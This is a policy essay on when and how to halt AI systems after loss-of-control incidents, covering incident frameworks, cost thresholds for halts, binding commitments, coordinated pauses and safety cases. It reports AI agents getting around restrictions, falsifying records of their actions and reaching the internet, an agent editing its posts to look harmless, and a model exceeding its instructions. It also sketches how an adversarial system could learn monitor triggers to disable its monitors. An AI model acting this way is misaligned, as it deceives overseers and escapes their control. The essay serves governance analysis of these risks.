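*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, May 2026) would limit automatic breakers mostly to accidents. Gruetzemacher writes about catastrophes in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly. He calls the loss of control accidental if it arises from the way systems interact, for example when many agents react to one another too fast for people to follow, and adversarial if a system deliberately works against the people overseeing it.

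He argues that the danger in an accident stops once something breaks the connection, so an automatic breaker can act quickly and reset easily. But an adversary adapts to each measure, so people should choose measures deliberately, require higher authority for more drastic ones, and keep each in place until they have verified that it is safe to lift. He sorts the responses into three classes of severity.

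| Severity | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0, no major limits on infrastructure | Automatic kill switches, isolation, required human approval | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, other AI systems deployed against it |
| Class 1, major limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, division of national networks, control of computing power | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
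| Class 2, widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

Gruetzemacher thinks automatic breakers are generally unsuitable for Class 2, because a false alarm could cut off food, water and medical care for billions of people. He allows for breakers with extreme thresholds in case people have already lost the ability to respond. At every level, a breaker should disconnect the system by default if someone or something has tampered with it.

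The division makes sense if you know which kind of emergency you have. Gruetzemacher acknowledges some overlap, but he leaves detection and verification out of his framework, and the decision to halt comes at that stage.

On July 8, nobody could have classified what was happening at OpenAI. Agents were starting to coordinate on a large scale though no one had intended them to, which matches one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident. They also got around restrictions, falsified records of their actions and returned to the internet after a repair, as an adversary would. But they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. AISI's agent is no easier to classify. When someone challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless, but AISI concluded that it had acted to complete its assigned task.

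These incidents were far smaller than the catastrophes Gruetzemacher has in mind, and he suggests extreme events may often be easier to detect. But recognizing a catastrophe does not reveal its cause, and people would have little time to find it. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, ran two exercises in 2025 about an urgent loss of control at an AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that monitoring and response lagged well behind what the models could do.

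Whether an incident is accidental or adversarial matters less for small halts than the framework implies, because the Class 0 response isolates the system in both cases. An operator can do that automatically and investigate afterwards. The distinction matters much more for the restart. Staff who mistake an accident for an adversary keep a harmless system off for too long, while the opposite mistake puts an adversarial system back in operation with any copies or stolen passwords it has left elsewhere still in place. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat brings back the original problem. It is safer to apply the adversarial standard for restarting until investigators can show that the incident was an accident.

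There is a case for deliberating before even a small halt. An adversarial system could learn from an automatic stop what its operators can see. If it worked out the trigger, it might set off halts on purpose, perhaps to shut down the agents that monitor it. People who suspect such a system might do better to watch it quietly until they can stop every copy at once. But they would be relying on their judgment of its intentions and of how much time they have, and Gruetzemacher himself expects that some losses of control could happen faster than people can decide what to do.

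## Fixed rules against judgment in the moment

When an emergency leaves time to decide, people can wait for the warning and then weigh the danger against the harm a halt would do, or they can follow a response they committed to in advance.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the system causes a disaster during the period a halt would cover, *L* the loss the halt would avert, and *C* the cost of the halt. Halting costs *C* for certain. Letting the system run costs *L* with probability *p*, or *p* × *L* on average. Halting is the cheaper choice when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so the threshold is:

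threshold for *p* = *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose a halt costs $1 billion and would avert a loss of $200 billion. The halt is then justified if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%. A 1% chance, for example, is an expected loss of $2 billion, twice the cost of the halt. These figures are invented, but OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm on a similar scale, as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

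| Case | Cost of halting | Loss averted | Halt if the chance of disaster is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1 billion | $200 billion | 0.5% |
| Many users have come to depend on the system | $20 billion | $200 billion | 10% |
| The decider pays the whole original cost but bears a tenth of the loss | $1 billion | $20 billion | 5% |

Once users depend on a system, a 1% chance of disaster no longer justifies stopping it, even though the system is no safer. In the last row, the company would lose revenue during a halt, while other people would bear most of the damage from a disaster. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the company does best to keep the system running, even though a halt would be better for society as a whole.

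A sensible threshold can also look foolish in practice. If each halt costs $1 billion and a disaster would cost $200 billion, halting at a 0.5% chance of disaster breaks even. But on average, 199 of every 200 halts will be unnecessary, and long before a halt averted a disaster, people would be asking why the rule kept stopping a harmless system.

Nobody can measure the chance of a disaster to half a percent, so a written rule has to use an observable event, such as an agent reaching the internet. Someone has to judge in advance how much danger that event indicates.

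### Why people bind themselves

A company that bears a tenth of the loss has a conflict of interest. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) describes a separate problem, which remains even when everyone agrees on the goal and the decider correctly predicts the effect of every action. People act based on what they expect the decider to do later. A decider who always does what is best at the moment treats those earlier actions as fixed, even though the habit of deciding that way helped cause them.

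One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build houses. If people knew that the government would never build levees there, they would live elsewhere. But they know that once enough houses stand there, protecting them will be sensible. So people build the houses, and the government builds the levees. The government never makes a foolish decision, yet the outcome is worse than if a law had prohibited the houses.

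The economists' main example was inflation. A central bank can reduce unemployment for a while by letting prices rise faster than people expect. But people come to expect the faster rise, and the country ends up with more inflation and no less unemployment than if a rule had forced the bank to keep prices stable.

Customers of an AI service resemble the people on the flood plain. Suppose they could keep a fallback service ready for a total of $300 million a year. A halt would cost $1 billion with the fallback and $20 billion without it. Suppose they are then warned of a 3% chance of a $200 billion disaster.

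| | Cost of halting | Average cost of continuing | Best choice at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers have a fallback | $1 billion | $6 billion | Halt |
| Customers have no fallback | $20 billion | $6 billion | Continue |

Customers who expect the service to keep running have no reason to pay for a fallback, and because they have no fallback, the service does keep running. If they had believed a promise to halt it, they would have prepared, and the warning would have cost $1 billion instead of $6 billion. At these prices, the fallback is worth having if such warnings come more often than about once every 17 years.

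The promise works only if customers believe it. If they don't, they won't prepare, and when the warning comes, the company will face a halt that costs $20 billion and have good reason to break its promise.

### The case for judgment

Fischer recounts in *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* that economists used to argue against fixed rules on the grounds that officials who were free to decide could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would have prescribed. Kydland and Prescott showed that this argument leaves out what people expect, but they did not show that rules cope well with surprises.

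Milton Friedman's best-known rule was that the central bank should increase the money supply by the same percentage every year. This rule works badly when people suddenly want to hold more cash, because it does not supply the extra money, and the shortage disrupts the economy. Uneasy Money, a blog on monetary economics, points out that the economy would constantly be adjusting to disturbances caused by the policy itself.

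A stopping rule for AI could misfire in a similar way. OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A rule that stopped every advanced model after a serious breach would also stop the models fighting the intruder. Someone writing the rule before models did that work could easily overlook this.

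The people in charge may also know something the rule does not take into account. Suppose an alert normally means a 1% chance of disaster, which is enough to justify a halt at the original figures. But the engineers know that a faulty update an hour ago set off the same alert in several harmless runs, and they put the chance at 0.01%. Continuing then costs $20 million on average, and under the rule they must spend $1 billion to avoid that loss. Or they may know of a danger that triggers no alert. No rule existed for most of the halts of 2026, and those halts would not have happened without judgment.

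Outsiders can't easily tell whether engineers kept a system running because they knew better or because they wanted their results. Even people with no obvious reason to delay can decide badly under pressure. In October 1987, when exchanges had no common rule, the CME stopped trading partly because of a false rumor. The argument for letting staff use their judgment is much stronger when they want to stop without a rule requiring it than when they want to continue despite a rule forbidding it, because a company bears much of the harm from an unnecessary halt itself, whereas the harm from a missed halt falls mostly on others. If staff may override a halt, they should at least have to record what they knew, so that someone can check it later.

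### What makes a commitment hold

Exchanges have little reason to break the market-wide rule. Halts are short and end by default, and they close every exchange at once, so none can take another's business. Even so, China abandoned its rule after four days, when the halts seemed to do harm.

An AI company that halts alone may be out of action for weeks while its competitors keep working, which reduces the benefit of halting and raises its cost. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a competitor's model would cause the same disaster anyway. Halting alone then averts an average of only $40 billion of the disaster's $200 billion cost. If departing customers also raise the cost of the halt from $1 billion to $2 billion, the threshold for halting rises from 0.5% to 5%. In February 2026, Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

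The reasoning applies only to harm that would happen anyway, for instance when an attacker can switch to another company's model. It does not excuse a company from stopping its own agents when they are breaking into other people's computers, because stopping them prevents damage whatever competitors do.

A promise is also weak if whoever made it can change it. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's top leadership can accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Outsiders therefore can't count on the requirements staying the same once they become a burden to OpenAI.

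Automatic controls are harder to abandon in the moment because someone has to act to prevent the halt. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that training would stop automatically if its monitoring detected that a model had reached the internet. It also said that research systems could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The automatic stop is a real circuit breaker, with a condition that software can check. The September 20 run, which took hours to stop by hand, would have met that condition. But the 35 seconds start with the order, so they don't include the time people take to decide.

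A court or regulator can bind a company from outside. In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court for an emergency order to halt ChatGPT's development until outsiders had approved its safeguards. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes the state's filing as claiming that OpenAI and its fellow defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. OpenAI replied that it was open to policies covering the whole industry rather than one company. That answer serves OpenAI's interests, but it is also consistent with the arithmetic above, since an order against one company leaves its competitors free to continue.

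Making companies pay for the damage is an alternative to forbidding them to run their AI systems. In the example, a company that bore the entire loss would choose the 0.5% threshold without any rule. thezvi thinks some expected damage is acceptable if OpenAI can easily pay for it and does. This condition excludes the worst cases, because a company with $20 billion can't pay for $200 billion of damage, and the threat of a larger bill won't make it more careful.

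### Pausing together

In 2023 Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers deal with the problem of competitors by pausing together. Companies would test their models for dangerous abilities. If one model failed, its developer would stop work on it, and the other leading developers would pause too, because they were probably building something similar. Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explained the scheme in Marketplace's *You realized the AI you’re creating may be dangerous. Now what?*. He contrasted it with an open letter from March 2023 that called for one general six-month pause. His plan might lead to many pauses, each triggered by evidence and none with an arbitrary length.

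If every company stops, nobody else causes the disaster and customers have no unpaused competitor to switch to. In the example, the threshold goes back to 0.5%. But each company also stops for the others' false alarms. If five developers each have a 2% chance a year of failing a test by mistake, each would pause needlessly about once every ten years, instead of once every fifty years if it stopped only for its own failures.

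Schuett considered the lack of good tests the main obstacle. The tests then available did not cover every dangerous ability, and only a handful of organizations could run them. Competition law was another obstacle, since an agreement between rival companies to stop work was probably illegal. He suggested that developers instead sign separate contracts with the same auditor, each requiring a pause after a failed test. He did not want the scheme to stay voluntary, and expected governments would eventually have to enforce it. A shared pause gives companies a reason to test less thoroughly, because finding a problem stops everyone, including the company that found it. An outside auditor would also help counter that incentive.

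Companies have since moved towards common standards, but much less towards pausing together:

- **2023:** OpenAI had already called for public standards on when to stop a training run, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*.
- **May 2024:** Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies, and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each company wrote its own policy.
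- **September 2026:** Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, set out OpenAI's case for mandatory national rules and shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Sam Altman said days later that companies need not wait for a law or an exemption from competition law to start giving the public confidence in their safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. He added that pacing did not mean stopping. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027, thezvi reported.
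- **November 2026:** OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds.

In its November essay, OpenAI complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and said its pause that September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. Competition law still discourages developers from coordinating their pauses. When OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model that month, thezvi urged Anthropic to hold back its next large model in return, but without announcing or promising it because of the legal risk, which would give competitors little to rely on.

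For the shared thresholds, OpenAI favors perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of about eight, and lower is better. Software can calculate perplexity exactly, which avoids arguments like those over how to score cheating on a test. But companies would have to use the same text and units, and reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without improving its predictions. OpenAI would also use other evaluations, and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the model. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI's concession that interpreting such standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment".

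### Keeping users served during a halt

Whom a halt affects depends on what is halted. A pause in training mainly affects the developer. OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research in August, according to Help Net Security, and Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that the company paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. Customers could still use the models they already had. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest with users than its predecessor and more willing to exceed its instructions, but customers kept the predecessor, which was less than a month old.

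Withdrawing a service is far more expensive for users. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what the 19 days without Fable 5 cost its users. As a rough calculation, if 2 million businesses each lost $500 a day for 20 days, they would lose $20 billion in total. A fallback that does 95% of the work would reduce each business's loss to $25 a day and the total to $1 billion. In the example at the start, this reduction alone lowers the threshold for a halt from 10% to 0.5%.

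An average also doesn't show who is hurt most. Most of those businesses might lose an hour's work a day, but a small clinic that had replaced its night staff with an AI service might have to turn patients away. Users like the clinic most need a fallback, and some could not afford one.

When a model is suspended, users can fall back on the developer's previous model, which is familiar and ready to run but may have the same fault if the company trained it in the same way. A competitor's model is less likely to share the fault, but the competitor may lack the computing power to take on millions of new users overnight, and its model would also be off in a coordinated halt of services. A joint pause should therefore cover training and new releases first, and leave older models running unless they have the same problem. For work that can't stop, people may have to keep the skill of doing it by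 hand.

The flood plain example suggests that a regulator should arrange this. Customers who expect no halt won't prepare for one, and each of them can hope that the others' dependence will keep the service running. A regulator could require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a tested fallback, much as a law could stop people from building on the plain. A halt would then do less harm, whether or not anyone believed the developer's promise to stop.

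### Starting from a stop

Aviation and nuclear power often use the opposite default, in which work may begin only after someone has made the case that it is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a report that makes a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.

Reversing the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose that before a training run, the evidence puts the chance of disaster between 0.1% and 3%, and the threshold is 0.5%. Under a halting rule, someone who wants to stop the run has to show that the chance is above 0.5%. With a safety case, the training team has to show that it is below 0.5%. Neither can be shown, so the run goes ahead under the halting rule but waits if a safety case is required. Unclear evidence is normal. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic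 both got test results that could not rule out a dangerous ability.

A safety case also provides a rule for when a system can restart, which AI halts have lacked. If an incident disproves part of the safety argument, the system loses permission to run until the team fixes the argument.

On September 28, 2026, a week after its agent had reached a public chatbot, OpenAI proposed this default for reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". In the process described in 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the training team looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissent, which the team has to answer. A head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can veto the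 run. If a new finding undermines the case, a plan to pause every affected run takes effect.

The proposal also includes an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped on September 20, when a reviewer acknowledged the alert and the run continued. The rule to stop every run that depends on a disproved safety case is more useful, because it turns OpenAI's decision that week into a commitment.

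The proposal covers only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI partly filled this gap in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its public release. The company acknowledged that the new requirements slow its releases.

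It is less certain that anyone can write a sound safety case for an advanced model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, of a doctoral training centre for safe AI systems at the University of York, argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the approach needs rethinking from its foundations. Rare failures are a particular difficulty. An online discussion, *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, gives the example of a model that very occasionally turns against people and then sends all its other copies the argument that convinced it. If this happens once in 10 million sessions, a company that runs a million sessions a day can expect it about every ten days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher, testers would need about 30 million sessions without a failure, and those sessions would have to resemble real use.

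A safety case for training is easier to write because it can rely on containment as well as on the model's good behavior. If a training run has no internet connection, the team mainly has to show that the containment works. But OpenAI's red-teaming agents found weaknesses in nearly every service with an outside connection, so the containment also needs constant testing.

The standard for accepting a safety case matters as much as the evidence. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom thezvi quotes, objected that OpenAI assumes its training must go ahead and then tries to minimize incidents. In his view, the company should train only if it can guarantee not to interfere with other people's systems. No one can guarantee that absolutely, so applying his standard strictly would stop nearly all such training. But his objection shows how this default could fail. If executives assume each run has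 to happen, they will treat the safety case as paperwork and approve it every time.

Outside reviewers could make that harder. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports but may not suppress a finding just because it is unfavorable. He welcomed the agreements but argued that they fall short of Altman's pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can tell the public that a safety case is weak, but under OpenAI's September proposal the company's own executives hold the vetoes.
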